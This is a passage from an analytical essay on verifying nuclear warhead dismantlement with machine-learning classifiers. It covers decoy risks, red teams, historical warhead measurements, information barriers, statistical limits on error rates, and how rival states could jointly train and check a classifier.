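Developers can add decoys to the training set, as Lyu and colleagues did with their altered uranium cores. This should reduce the number of decoys that pass, but the training set cannot include every possible decoy. If 20 properties of an object could each take three values, there would be about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) combinations, while Sandia's larger training set had about 73,000 examples. Adding close imitations can also increase false alarms, as happened when Sandia's image classifiers found fewer real uranium cylinders after training on lookalikes.

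Outlier detection gives the classifier a third possible answer, that a measurement is too unlike the training data to judge. A simple version uses

*z* = (*x* − μ)/σ,

where *x* is some feature of the measurement, and μ and σ are its average and standard deviation among simulated warheads. Suppose μ is 100, σ is 5, and the program flags anything more than three standard deviations away. It will flag a crude decoy at 60 even if nobody simulated one like it. It will miss a decoy at 110, and it will flag a genuine warhead of an unusual design at 120.

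Lalor and colleagues cite 2024 work by Leonard and co-authors that applies outlier detection to the gamma spectra of fission products. Outlier detection should be good at catching broken equipment and clumsy substitutions, but it is less suited to catching a careful host, whose decoy would resemble a genuine warhead in whatever features the program checks.

### Independent red teams and their limits

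A red team tries to defeat a system so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. It comes closer to measuring the worst case than a test set does, because it searches for errors, but its results give only a lower limit. If the team's best decoy passes 30% of the time, the worst case is at least 30%, and even if all its decoys fail, a better one may still exist.

The team would need to know how warheads are built, so its members would mostly have to come from weapons laboratories. Vavrek and colleagues want American and possibly Russian laboratories to take part in future work, partly because universities cannot measure weapons isotopes in classified shapes. These laboratories would have a conflict of interest, because a decoy that could pass would be useful to their own governments, which might prefer not to report it. A team from a state without nuclear weapons would have less reason to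 withhold such a finding but would know less about warheads.

Software can do some of the searching, and it can try far more candidates than people can. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Antineutrino-based Nuclear Reactor Safeguards* uses a method for reactor monitoring in which one program learns to work against another. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) uses varied test inputs to expose malicious detector code. But if an automated search relies on the same simulation as the classifier, it may also miss the physics that the simulation leaves out.

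### Secrecy and random choice

Turturica and Iancu would withhold the network from the host and limit the number of test measurements. If the host can learn the network's result for only *k* candidates, its chance of finding one that passes in the earlier example is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 5% for five candidates and 10% for ten, compared with 40% for 50.

This protection depends on the network staying secret for as long as it is used under the treaty. A single leak would let the host test decoys on it privately, without limit. The host might also be able to develop decoys on a substitute network, because inputs that mislead one model often mislead others.

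Making random choices during the inspection is safer. A host that knows everything about Engel and Danagoulian's method still doesn't know the angles from which inspectors will measure its decoy. Inspectors could similarly pick a classifier at random from several trained networks, but this would help only if the networks accept different decoys, which is doubtful if they all learned from the same simulations.

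### Combining different measurements

Suppose an object must pass both a gamma test and a neutron test. If their random errors are independent for any given decoy, it passes both with probability *a*₁(*d*) × *a*₂(*d*), and the host will look for the decoy with the highest product. Three invented decoys show the effect:

| Decoy | Passes gamma test | Passes neutron test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
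| A | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| B | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The host's best chance of getting a decoy through is 90% against either test alone and 25% against both. But a fourth decoy that passed each test 90% of the time would pass both 81% of the time, so the second test would add little. Combining the tests therefore works best when decoys that are likely to pass one are likely to fail the other.

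Radiographs and resonance measurements should complement each other. Outside the resonance lines, the MIT spectra for uranium and lead were nearly the same, so Vavrek and colleagues infer that a radiograph would probably miss a decoy with the same mass per unit area. A radiograph does show shape, which their experiment did not test.

Every extra test adds false alarms. Two independent tests that each reject 2% of genuine warheads would together reject about 4%. The host must also certify another instrument and protect another set of secret data.

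### Tracking the object and the cost of cheating

Inspectors can also rely on where an object has been, as Engel and Danagoulian do for the reference warhead, which inspectors pick at random from a missile base. Seals protect the weapon on the way to the dismantling site. They include tags whose randomly arranged reflective particles are very hard to copy. At the site, both sides watch to make sure nobody adds or removes anything. American and European laboratories have practised such procedures.

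This evidence does not depend on a classifier, so a decoy that exploits a weakness in the software has no advantage against it. But the evidence covers only the period after the inspectors take over. A warhead on an active missile is probably real, because a dummy there would weaken the host's forces. A warhead from storage has no such history, and a host could substitute a decoy most easily in storage. A classifier would therefore be most useful for stored warheads, because the other evidence about them is weakest.

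Defenders of classifiers can reply that, besides fooling the classifier, the host must build the decoy, keep the project and the real warhead hidden, and pass every other check. With invented chances of 80% for building the decoy, 70% for keeping the secret, 90% for passing the classifier and 40% for passing the other checks, the scheme would succeed about 20% of the time. If exposed, the host could lose the treaty and much of its credibility.

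Hecla and Danagoulian write in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* that only hoaxes "valuable from a manufacturing standpoint" matter. If a decoy takes as much plutonium and precision work as a warhead, the host saves nothing by making it. Many of the strange inputs that fool a classifier would take that much to build or would be impossible to build.

I find this reply convincing for a host that wants to keep one or two warheads, since that would hardly be worth the risk, but less convincing for a large scheme. If 50 decoys each had an independent 90% chance of passing, all 50 would pass only 0.5% of the time. But if they were identical copies of a design that the classifier always accepts, all 50 would pass, and only the other checks could catch them.

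## What tests on real warheads and stand-ins can establish

A classifier's false alarms are easier to study than its false acceptances, because it can be tested on existing warheads, while decoys would have to be built. Verification instruments have measured real warheads and their parts several times since 1989. Most of these instruments checked attributes or matched templates, but their measurements also show where simulated warheads differ from real ones.

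### One warhead on a Soviet cruiser

In the Black Sea experiment of 5 July 1989, the Soviet Navy let American physicists put a germanium detector on the launch tube of a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had arranged the visit with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990) reports that neither government had previously knowingly let outsiders bring such a detector so close to a warhead.

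*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports a 24-minute measurement with the detector about 73 cm from the missile's centre. The detector recorded 393 counts per second there, 36 on the empty tube next to the missile and 11 on the deck. The spectrum had clear peaks from uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and the team published it with a list of the lines. The team's only evidence that this was the one nuclear weapon on board was their hosts' statement.

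Soviet teams failed to detect the warhead with an array of sodium iodide detectors on a passing landing ship, but succeeded with neutron detectors on a helicopter. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990) describe the helicopter test in *The Black Sea Experiment*. They divided the ship carrying the warhead into ten zones and set a threshold three standard deviations above background. From about 30 metres away, the warhead's zone was 6.87 counts per second above background, against a threshold of 2.49. Another zone, with no declared warhead, reached 2.33 against a threshold of 2.32. The team marked it "maybe", though their rule, strictly applied, would have raised a false alarm.

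Belyaev and colleagues also list four American ships on which the helicopter system detected nuclear weapons in 1978 and 1979. The US Navy neither confirms nor denies that its ships carry such weapons, so nobody outside the Navy can tell whether those detections were correct.

The gamma spectrum surprised the Americans, who had based their expectations on calculations with highly simplified warhead models. The uranium-238 line at 1,001 keV was weaker than expected, which meant that all the uranium was highly enriched. The detector also picked up low-energy gamma rays from uranium-235. A millimetre of lead would have stopped about two-thirds of these, so there could be almost no heavy metal between the uranium and the detector. Lyu and colleagues later used a warhead model from the same set of calculations, one with a layer of depleted uranium around its core.

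Fetter and colleagues then tried to work out the design from the spectrum. Their initial model, a shell of uranium around a shell of plutonium, did not fit the data. When they added a light material next to the plutonium, many models fitted, with plutonium masses ranging from 3 to 6 kg, so they concluded that the measurement revealed no sensitive design details. They did learn from traces of uranium-232 in the warhead that the Soviet Union had used uranium recycled from reactors, a fact that a host might also want to keep from a rival.

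### Weapon parts in American plants

American laboratories have much more experience with their own weapons. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, report that a Sandia instrument had been in use since 1994 at Pantex, the plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads. It checked stored pits, the plutonium components of warheads, by comparing each pit's gamma spectrum with a template. Also at Pantex, staff moved weapons and parts past a fixed detector at walking pace. According to the *Interim Technical Report on Radiation Signatures for Monitoring Nuclear-Warhead Dismantlement*, from about 1997, a few seconds of data were enough for objects of the same type to match closely and objects of different types to match poorly.

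The Trusted Radiation Identification System, or TRIS, adapts this method for arms control. It sorts gamma rays into 17 energy groups and compares them with the template inside a sealed processor, using a score of the form

χ² = (1/*N*) Σ (mᵢ − tᵢ)² / σᵢ².

Here mᵢ is the measured count in group *i*, tᵢ is the template's count, σᵢ is the allowed uncertainty and *N* is the number of groups compared. If every group is off by twice its allowed uncertainty, the score is 4. TRIS confirms an object only if the score is below 4.

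Part of σ covers ordinary differences between objects of the same type. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, allows 1% for these differences in the main plutonium region, 20% around a line from americium-241 and 30% around one from uranium-232. Americium builds up as plutonium ages, and by Fetter and colleagues' figures, its signal nearly triples between 5 and 20 years. A classifier trained on simulations that left out this ageing could reject genuine warheads because they are old.

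*Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer version that still matches templates. Seager and colleagues gave no error rates for the earlier versions. In *Template Measurement Approach*, presented at a workshop with Chinese experts, Tewell (2014) reported that the Pantex demonstrations had clearly distinguished different types of weapon. He added that it would take a large population of like and unlike items to find out how strict the comparison could be.

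*Successful Blind Testing NWIS Pits Los Alamos National Laboratory* (1998) reports the clearest published score, from a blind test at Los Alamos in August 1997. A team from Oak Ridge recorded neutron and gamma signatures from six plutonium components. A US defence agency then gave the team five containers with declared contents. The team concluded that all five declarations were false, identified the pit type in four of the containers, and found that the fifth held a neutron source instead of a pit. The agency confirmed all of these findings.

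The system is very unlikely to have got all five right by luck, since random guessing among six known types and "none of these" would do so about once in 17,000 attempts. But no container had a true declaration, so the test did not directly measure how often the system would reject one. If the containers held the same components that had supplied the reference signatures, the test also left out the variation between one pit and the next.

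### Learned classifiers and real components

Around 2001, researchers at Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that handles uranium weapon parts, built what amounts to a learned classifier, which Mullens, Mattingly and colleagues describe in *Automated Template Matching Method for NMIS at the Y-12 National Security Complex*. The researchers placed a californium source on one side of a container and detectors on the other, and recorded when neutrons and gamma rays arrived after each fission in the source. About a dozen measurements represented each type of component. For every pair of types, the program picked the arrival times that best separated them, and each of these times counted as a vote for the type that an unknown object resembled more. The program chose the type with the fewest defeats.

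The program learned its rule from labelled measurements of real components, so it never had to apply a rule learned from simulations to real objects. Mullens and colleagues write that the right type usually won every comparison, with an occasional tie. They published figures only for four aluminium blocks. The program identified all four, two by narrow votes of 7 to 3 and 6 to 4.

The papers on classifiers trained on simulations, from Sandia and Bucharest in 2023 and Beijing in 2025, report no test on a warhead, a weapon component or archived measurements of either. A weapons laboratory may have run such a test without publishing it.

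The *Slava* spectrum would allow a small test of Sandia's gamma classifiers without secret data. It also came from a germanium detector and contains over half a million counts. Fetter and colleagues estimated that the plutonium was about 96% plutonium-239 and the uranium only 4% to 6% uranium-238, so the correct label would be "weapons-grade".

The *Slava* warhead could be a difficult test for the classifier that Padilla and colleagues trained. Uranium-232 made up only 0.1 to 0.2 parts per billion of the warhead's uranium, yet it gave rise to one of the most detectable lines in the spectrum, at 2,614 keV. The recipe that Padilla and colleagues list for highly enriched uranium contains no uranium-232, so a strong line at that energy in their training data would come mainly from background or from materials in the "everything else" class. Their classifier may therefore have learned to treat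 the line as evidence against a weapon. Adding uranium-232 to the simulations would be easy.

If American laboratories kept the data from Pantex, they could use it for a larger test. Tewell lists a germanium detector among the instruments used there. The laboratories could run the classifier on the secret spectra and publish only how many it identified correctly. Other states could not check the result, but a poor score would be useful to the developers, and the laboratories would have little reason to invent one.

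### A pit behind an information barrier

On 16 August 2000, Russian officials watched an American instrument measure a real pit at Los Alamos but did not see the data. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes the six attributes the instrument checked: the plutonium's presence, isotopic ratio, mass, age and symmetry, and the absence of oxide. The pit had the declared characteristics of weapons-grade plutonium.

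The Americans first measured two unclassified objects openly: a lopsided arrangement of fuel-grade plutonium plates and 1.5 kg of plutonium oxide. Both were expected to fail at least one attribute, so the visitors could check that the instrument did not pass everything. After the secret measurement, the Russians chose the oxide for a repeat measurement with the barrier switched on. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*, which dates the demonstration to August 2001, concentrates on results from the unclassified objects.

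The demonstration was good evidence that an information barrier can work with a real component. It was a weak test of accuracy because the hosts supplied the only pit and the thresholds were loose. The minimum mass was 500 grams, so a pit with 3 kg of plutonium would have passed the mass check with five-sixths of it missing. Seager, who reviewed a portable Sandia instrument that also checked plutonium attributes, warned that the instrument's mass threshold might have to be well below the real mass.

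### Reactor fuel and oxide as stand-ins

States without nuclear weapons can take part in tests when the objects are not secret. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which includes states with and without nuclear weapons, held such an exercise at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre in Mol at the end of 2019. *A measurement campaign in support of technologies for disarmament verification* reports that ten teams used gamma and neutron detectors to measure unused reactor fuel made of mixed uranium and plutonium oxides, in various amounts and behind different shielding materials.

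*Neutron coincidence counters for disarmament verification* (2023) reports that the fuel is up to 14% plutonium by weight, and that up to 93% of the plutonium is plutonium-239. That isotopic mix is close to weapons-grade, but the plutonium is diluted in uranium oxide, whereas a pit is concentrated metal. The oxygen also leads to extra neutrons, because alpha particles from plutonium release them when they hit light nuclei, so a neutron detector calibrated on oxide could give wrong results for metal.

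The exercise is especially relevant to classifiers because researchers also simulated the fuel. *Benchmarking Monte Carlo Simulations in the context of nuclear disarmament verification* describes neutron simulations of the different arrangements using the programs KENO, MCNP and Geant4. A classifier could be trained on such simulations and then tested on the measurements, as the Pacific Northwest networks were with ordinary sources.

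Sandia used plutonium oxide to test CONFIDANTE, an imager that compares two objects by checking whether their neutron images cancel out. *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (R&D World, 2017) reports that the images of two identical hemispheres at Livermore cancelled, but those of two different objects did not. The developers hoped to test it next at Pantex.

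### How little a perfect score proves

Suppose a classifier's true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent. The chance of no errors in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This approximation is too rough when *n* is very small, so the table uses the exact formula.

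| Tests without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | The pit at Los Alamos in 2000 |
| 5 | 45% | The blind test of 1997 |
| 30 | 9.5% | |
| 300 | 1.0% | |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

The 1997 blind test result was impressive, but a system that misidentified such containers 45% of the time would still have had a 5% chance of a perfect score.

When a test does contain errors, the calculation has to include every outcome at least as good as the one observed. The Bucharest network judged 30 of 32 simulated pairs correctly. The chance of two errors or fewer in 32 tests is

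(1 − *p*)³² + 32*p*(1 − *p*)³¹ + 496*p*²(1 − *p*)³⁰,

where 496 is the number of ways to choose two pairs out of 32. This falls to 2.5% at *p* = 0.208. In the other direction, the chance of two errors or more falls to 2.5% at *p* = 0.008. The 95% interval for the error rate therefore runs from 0.8% to 20.8%, which puts the accuracy between 79.2% and 99.2%.

Even that overstates the evidence, because the 32 pairs came from one warhead model and seven altered versions of it. Repeated measurements of one object mostly test counting noise and positioning. Testing many copies of one warhead design has a similar problem. If 300 warheads of three designs all pass, but the classifier's verdict depends entirely on the design, the test amounts to only three independent trials. The upper limit is then 63%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

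The formula also assumes that the test objects are a random sample of the objects the classifier will be used on. A good score on reactor fuel therefore does not limit the error rate on pits, and the same is true between one country's pits and another's. The *Slava* warhead surprised people who had modelled warheads themselves, which shows how large such differences can be.

An inspector could at least sample genuine warheads at random, by picking serial numbers from the host's stockpile. There is no stockpile of future decoys to sample from, so the formula cannot give an upper limit on how often the classifier would accept a cheating host's decoys as genuine.

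### A test in four stages

The experiments so far suggest testing a classifier trained on simulations in stages, starting with objects that anyone can examine and ending with objects that only the host can examine. The sequence below is a suggestion, not an agreed or published test plan.

Before each stage, the parties would freeze the classifier and write down a pass mark, which should be one that a good classifier can reach. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.5%, a rule that allows no errors in 300 tests would fail the classifier 78% of the time. Allowing two errors would let it pass 81% of the time, but the upper limit on the false-alarm rate after two errors would rise to about 2.1%. A classifier that is changed after failing would need to be tested on new objects.

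In tests with laboratory sources, the inspection instrument would measure ordinary isotopes behind different shielding and in different rooms. These tests would expose errors in the simulated detector and background. They involve no secrets, so either side could repeat them and examine every wrong answer, and thousands of measurements would be feasible. Before adaptation, the Pacific Northwest classifier would have failed these tests at any sensible pass mark.

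The next tests would use fissile stand-ins made of uranium and plutonium in unclassified forms, including metal if possible. They would test whether the simulation correctly handles impurities, ageing and the way dense material absorbs its own gamma rays. A neutral laboratory could fill the containers and keep the list of contents sealed until the verdicts were recorded. It should mix true and false declarations in proportions that the operators do not know. Secrecy would still be a minor problem, but few laboratories are allowed to handle enough material, and none of it would have the shape of a weapon component.

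**Weapon components.** From this stage on, the classifier would work behind an information barrier. The inspector would pick pits and uranium parts at random from several types and ages. Only the host's staff could prepare the containers, so the inspector would have to rely on their labels. The host could open containers of decoys made from unclassified material afterwards to prove what was inside, but it could not do that with a genuine pit, so the inspector could not tell a false alarm from an undeclared substitution.

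The last stage would test complete warheads, in which explosives, casings and other parts surround the fissile material. If each measurement took 24 minutes, as on the *Slava*, 300 warheads would take 120 hours. The inspector should require results for each design as well as a total, since a classifier could misclassify every warhead of a rare design and still score well overall. If the host considers those results too revealing, it could agree to disclose only whether every design met the pass mark.

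Secrecy would make problems hardest to fix in the last two stages. If a genuine warhead failed the test, only the host could examine the spectrum to find out why, and the inspector could not check the host's explanation. Tewell's list of unsolved problems includes how the two sides would resolve such false alarms. Fine-tuning on the measurements could raise accuracy, as it did with ordinary sources, but a network adjusted on warhead spectra might retain information about them in its weights. The host would then have good reason to keep the network secret, and if it did, the inspector could not examine it.

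## How rival states could build and check one classifier together

A staged test measures how often a classifier goes wrong, but the host and inspector must also be sure that the instrument at the inspection is the one they tested. The inspector confirms this through authentication, while the host uses certification to check that the instrument leaks no secrets. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, write that either is fairly easy alone. Doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private. During a private examination, an inspector could add a transmitter, or a host could rig the indicator lamps.

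### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The two states would have placed surplus weapons material, some of it still in the form of warhead parts, under permanent IAEA monitoring. According to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), the parties considered every method the agency already used for plutonium and uranium. Each could have revealed weapon secrets to anyone who saw the raw data, so the parties chose to measure attributes behind an information barrier.

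According to Smith's *AVNG*, all three parties took part in the initial design of an instrument called the AVNG. The United States paid for it, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute, built it. Its lamps showed whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.

The plan gave most of the control to the country hosting the inspections. Each instrument would come from that country, and its security officials would certify it. The IAEA would then authenticate the instrument, partly by measuring plutonium samples made to pass or fail every attribute. The agency's usual authentication methods did not fit these restrictions, and Shea, who ran its office for the project, called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task".

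VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG to Russian and American specialists in June 2009, seven years after the initiative had ended. *AVNG System Demonstration* describes a secure mode, in which the instrument showed only red and green lights, and an open mode for unclassified material, in which it displayed everything the detectors recorded. The visitors could therefore compare the lights with the data for a known sample, but not for a secret one. There seems to have been only one AVNG, so an inspector could not have picked a copy at random and taken another home.

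The IAEA never used the system for routine inspections. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, blames the incoming Bush and Putin administrations, which were less interested in the project than their predecessors. In its final report, the working group found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That seems optimistic, because MacArthur and colleagues still listed random selection and on-site testing as unfinished ten years later.

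The initiative also left out the hardest question about warheads, which is whether an object is actually a warhead or part of one. The parties agreed to accept secret forms of plutonium and uranium without establishing this. To establish it, they would have needed trusted templates, which raises the golden copy problem again.

### One design, two prototypes

The United Kingdom and Norway began a joint project in 2007, the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an information barrier they designed together. The British Atomic Weapons Establishment built one prototype and two Norwegian laboratories built another. Each prototype had a germanium detector and a box of ordinary commercial electronics that lit a green or red lamp and then deleted the data.

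Because the design was modular, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module before a measurement and hand over the original for examination. Afterwards, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

The two countries tested the prototypes in June 2009 at a mock dismantling plant in Norway. Norwegians played a nuclear-armed host, and Britons played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium. The lamp came on green all four times, which showed that the prototypes could detect cobalt. However, the host had supplied all the equipment, and nobody authenticated it during the exercise. A real inspector would also have needed evidence that the host had not tampered with it.

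In a follow-up exercise at a British weapons site in December 2010, the host again supplied and operated the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to a UK government presentation (2012). The host kept secret how its containers were built, so the Norwegian inspectors could not judge whether the seals or the detector would work on them.

In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two countries report later tests with real plutonium. In 2012 their team measured samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, with European inspectors present. The team then improved the analysis and tested the new version in 2014 on a different set of standard samples. By then the instrument could check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed value, but only in a laboratory.

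The team wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to find out which was easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly readable, but a compiler has to translate it into instructions for the processor, and an inspector must trust the translation. Assembly code corresponds closely to those instructions but is longer and harder to follow.

The UK and Norway did not catch every weakness in the method they designed together. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, applied it to plutonium measurements from the project. They found discrepancies in how it fitted the peaks, and concluded that its developers had paid too little attention to background radiation. Outsiders could find these problems because the project had published its method.

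The project also left the golden copy problem unsolved, because none of its measures could confirm that the object was the declared weapon. A green lamp and documents about the object's history made the declaration more believable, but the teams did not regard them as proof.

### Choosing among identical copies

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way for each side to examine the instrument privately. The two sides develop it together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one copy at random to use in the inspection and takes one or more others home to examine in any way they like. The remaining copies are stored under joint seal as spares. Both sides test the chosen copy together before using it.

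Suppose there are ten copies, the inspector uses one and takes three home, and the examination at home always finds tampering. If the host has altered *k* of the ten, the chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and takes home only good ones is

(*k*/10) × C(10 − *k*, 3) / C(9, 3),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

| Altered copies | Inspector uses one and misses the tampering | Inspector finds the tampering |
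|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 71% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83% |

The host's best chance of cheating successfully is 13%, with a 53% chance of exposure. Both sides would have to guard the copies from the moment of selection, because a host that could swap the chosen copy afterwards could cheat without relying on chance.

Random selection reveals differences between copies, but it would miss a mistake in the shared design. All ten copies would contain the mistake, and the three that the inspector takes home would still match the documents.

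### Checks on a trained model

The AVNG compared a plutonium ratio with 0.1, a rule that fits in one line of a treaty. A trained classifier's rule is a long list of numbers that depend on the simulation code, the simulated objects, their labels and the training run. MacArthur and colleagues would ban "black boxes", meaning any part of the system that either side does not fully understand. There seems to be no published procedure for applying this principle to training a warhead classifier. Lyu and colleagues would have both sides run the training together and seal the result, but someone could still rig the shared computer. In the checks below, each side repeats the work on its own machines. These checks are suggestions based on ordinary software practice.

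Most methods for jointly building and checking a classifier use digital fingerprints. A fingerprint program turns a file of any length into a short number, typically 256 binary digits long. Changing a single digit in the file produces an unrelated fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Two governments can therefore confirm that they hold the same million simulated spectra by comparing fingerprints.

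**Simulation code.** Each side would compile the program from its source code and run the same problems. They would also compare the results with those of an independently written program. If two Monte Carlo programs record *N*₁ and *N*₂ counts in a channel, the difference in standard errors is

*z* = (*N*₁ − *N*₂) / √(*N*₁ + *N*₂).

Counts of 10,300 and 10,000 give *z* = 2.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the 8,127 channels of Sandia's spectra, about 22 should differ by more than three standard errors by chance alone, so the parties need to agree in advance how many discrepancies are too many. They would also need to measure real sources to catch errors that both programs share.

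If one side chose the simulated objects used to train the classifier, it could leave out those that would help expose a decoy. The parties could instead agree on a program that generates the objects and start it from a random number that neither side controls. To produce that number, the host picks a secret number and sends the inspector its cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. The inspector replies with a number of their own, and the host then reveals its number, which must match the hash. If the numbers are 417 and 925, the parties add them and keep the last three digits, 342. Real secret numbers would have to be much longer, since the inspector could find a three-digit one by hashing all 1,000 possibilities. The parties would still have to negotiate the generator's ranges, which determine what kinds of warhead and decoy it can produce.

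**Labels.** Each side would write its own labelling program from the agreed definition, and the two sides would compare results. This would expose vague definitions as well as tampering. If the treaty defined weapons-grade plutonium as 94% plutonium-239, for example, one team might round 93.6% up and the other might not. Recomputing every label takes little effort and would be a much stronger check than sampling. If someone had altered 100 of 73,000 labels, a random check of 1,000 would miss all the altered ones about a quarter of the time.

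Each side would repeat the training run from the same data and starting weights. The results may still differ slightly, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Fast processors often add in an unpredictable order, and small differences can grow over many training steps. The parties would have to fix the order, which slows training, and save the weights at intervals. With 1,000 saved versions, they could find where two runs first diverged by comparing about ten pairs of fingerprints.

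**Final weights.** The fingerprint of the weights in the instrument should match that of the retrained model. An instrument can display any fingerprint it has stored, so the inspector should use their own equipment to read the memory of the copies taken home. The inspector would have to rely on random selection for the copy that measured the warhead.

The decision threshold needs its own check because a small change to it could alter many verdicts. If the agreed threshold is 0.70, each side could feed in unclassified test spectra that should score 0.69 and 0.71 and see whether the lamp changes. The parties should set the threshold before either knows how its own test objects score.

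Each side could also prepare a secret test set. It would hand over the set's fingerprint before training starts and reveal the set only after both sides have frozen the weights. The secrecy would keep the developers from tuning the model to the test, and the fingerprint would expose any attempt to swap in harder examples after seeing the model. The inspector's set would consist mainly of possible decoys, and the host's of simulated objects it considers realistic. Revealing the set would put the inspector at a disadvantage, because the host would learn which decoys pass. To avoid this, a neutral laboratory could run the test and publish only the totals.

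Inspection of a trained model cannot rule out every hidden fault.

Fine-tuning the network on measurements of the host's own warheads would make it more accurate but would undermine these checks. The inspector could not repeat the last stage of training, and repeating the training is the best check on the model.

### Simple rules and deep networks

At one weight per second, a person could read Sandia's linear classifier in nine hours, but would need 96 days of nonstop reading for the first part of the more accurate version with a buffer.

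Inspectors can also learn more from reading the weights of a linear rule, because each weight has the same effect whatever the rest of the spectrum looks like. If one channel has a weight of 3 and another a weight of −1, moving 1% of the spectrum's total counts from the second channel to the first always raises the score by 0.04. An inspector can therefore calculate from the weights the highest score that any mixture of known materials could reach.

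In a network, the effect of one channel depends on the others. For example, if a unit outputs max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), raising *x* from 0 to 0.5 changes nothing when *y* is 0 but raises the output by 0.5 when *y* is 1. When a network has thousands of such units, an inspector can read every weight and still not know how it will respond to an untested object.

Retraining is also easier to check for a linear rule. With the usual loss and a small penalty on large weights, there is only one best set of weights, so two governments could write their own training programs in different programming languages and should arrive at almost the same numbers. Two training runs of a deep network can produce very different weights with similar accuracy, so the parties would have to reproduce one run exactly.

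Even if inspectors can read the classifier's rule, they must also be able to check the device that runs it. Padilla and colleagues describe the crux of the verification problem as building an information barrier that an inspector can authenticate. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes an information barrier with open-source modules and short Python scripts that compare an object with a template. An inspector could read the scripts, but they run on a version of Linux, whose code is far longer and includes many functions that the measurement does not need. For a linear classifier, the parties could use a much simpler device that only adds and compares.

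Sandia's networks did only a few percentage points better than the linear rule on simulated spectra, which is too little to justify giving up a rule that both sides can follow. Errors still matter, and an unreliable rule is no use even if both sides can read it, so a network could be worth adopting. But it should first have to do clearly better than the linear rule on measurements of real plutonium and uranium.

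### Repeats, false alarms and updates

The teams in the 2009 exercise had to negotiate many details on site, although they thought they had settled most issues on an earlier visit. Norway and the United Kingdom recommend that a treaty define both sides' rights beforehand. For a classifier, the right to repeat a measurement would be the most contentious.

Either side should be able to ask for a repeat, but the number of attempts has to be fixed. Suppose a decoy has a 10% chance of passing each time. If the host may try five times and needs only one pass, the decoy gets through 41% of the time. If the rule is two passes out of three, the decoy's chance falls to 2.8%, while a genuine warhead with a 95% chance of passing each time gets through 99.3% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent. To make independence more likely, the parties could use another randomly chosen copy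 for the repeat, after checking it with one sample that should pass and one that should fail.

If the classifier rejects a genuine warhead because of the warhead's design, it will reject it again each time the test is repeated. The parties could put a rejected object under joint seal, counting it neither as dismantled nor as evidence of cheating, while they check it using a different kind of measurement and records of where it had been. If every failure involved the same declared type, classifier error would be more likely than if the failures were spread across several types, although a host using one kind of decoy could produce the same pattern.

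Deleting the data makes such disputes harder to resolve. The British and Norwegian instrument erased its measurement as soon as the lamp came on, so even the host could not look for the cause of a red light. The parties could instead keep the spectrum under joint seal until they closed the case, but the host would then have a secret record to protect.

An update after deployment should need approval from both sides, since either could have vetoed the original design. Norway and the United Kingdom found that changes to procedures in a weapons facility may also need consent from the host's safety and security regulators, which can take a long time to get. The existing version would stay in use in the meantime. Before approving a new one, both sides would repeat the training checks, run the old and new versions on the same open test set, and examine every changed verdict. A host that had just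 had a false alarm would probably ask for a lower threshold, which would clear its warhead but also let more decoys through.

A veto is riskier once inspections have begun, because either side could use it to block a necessary repair. The treaty would need a fallback, such as returning to attribute measurements if the parties can't agree within 90 days. In the scheme from Bucharest, the independent authority that owns the algorithm could keep the approved versions, but the two states would still have to decide whether it could approve changes over their objections.

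States need such rules even when their relations are friendly. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Their teams became friendlier as they worked together on exercises, and the two countries warn that inspectors can mistake growing trust in their hosts for confidence in the process.

### How much reliability is enough

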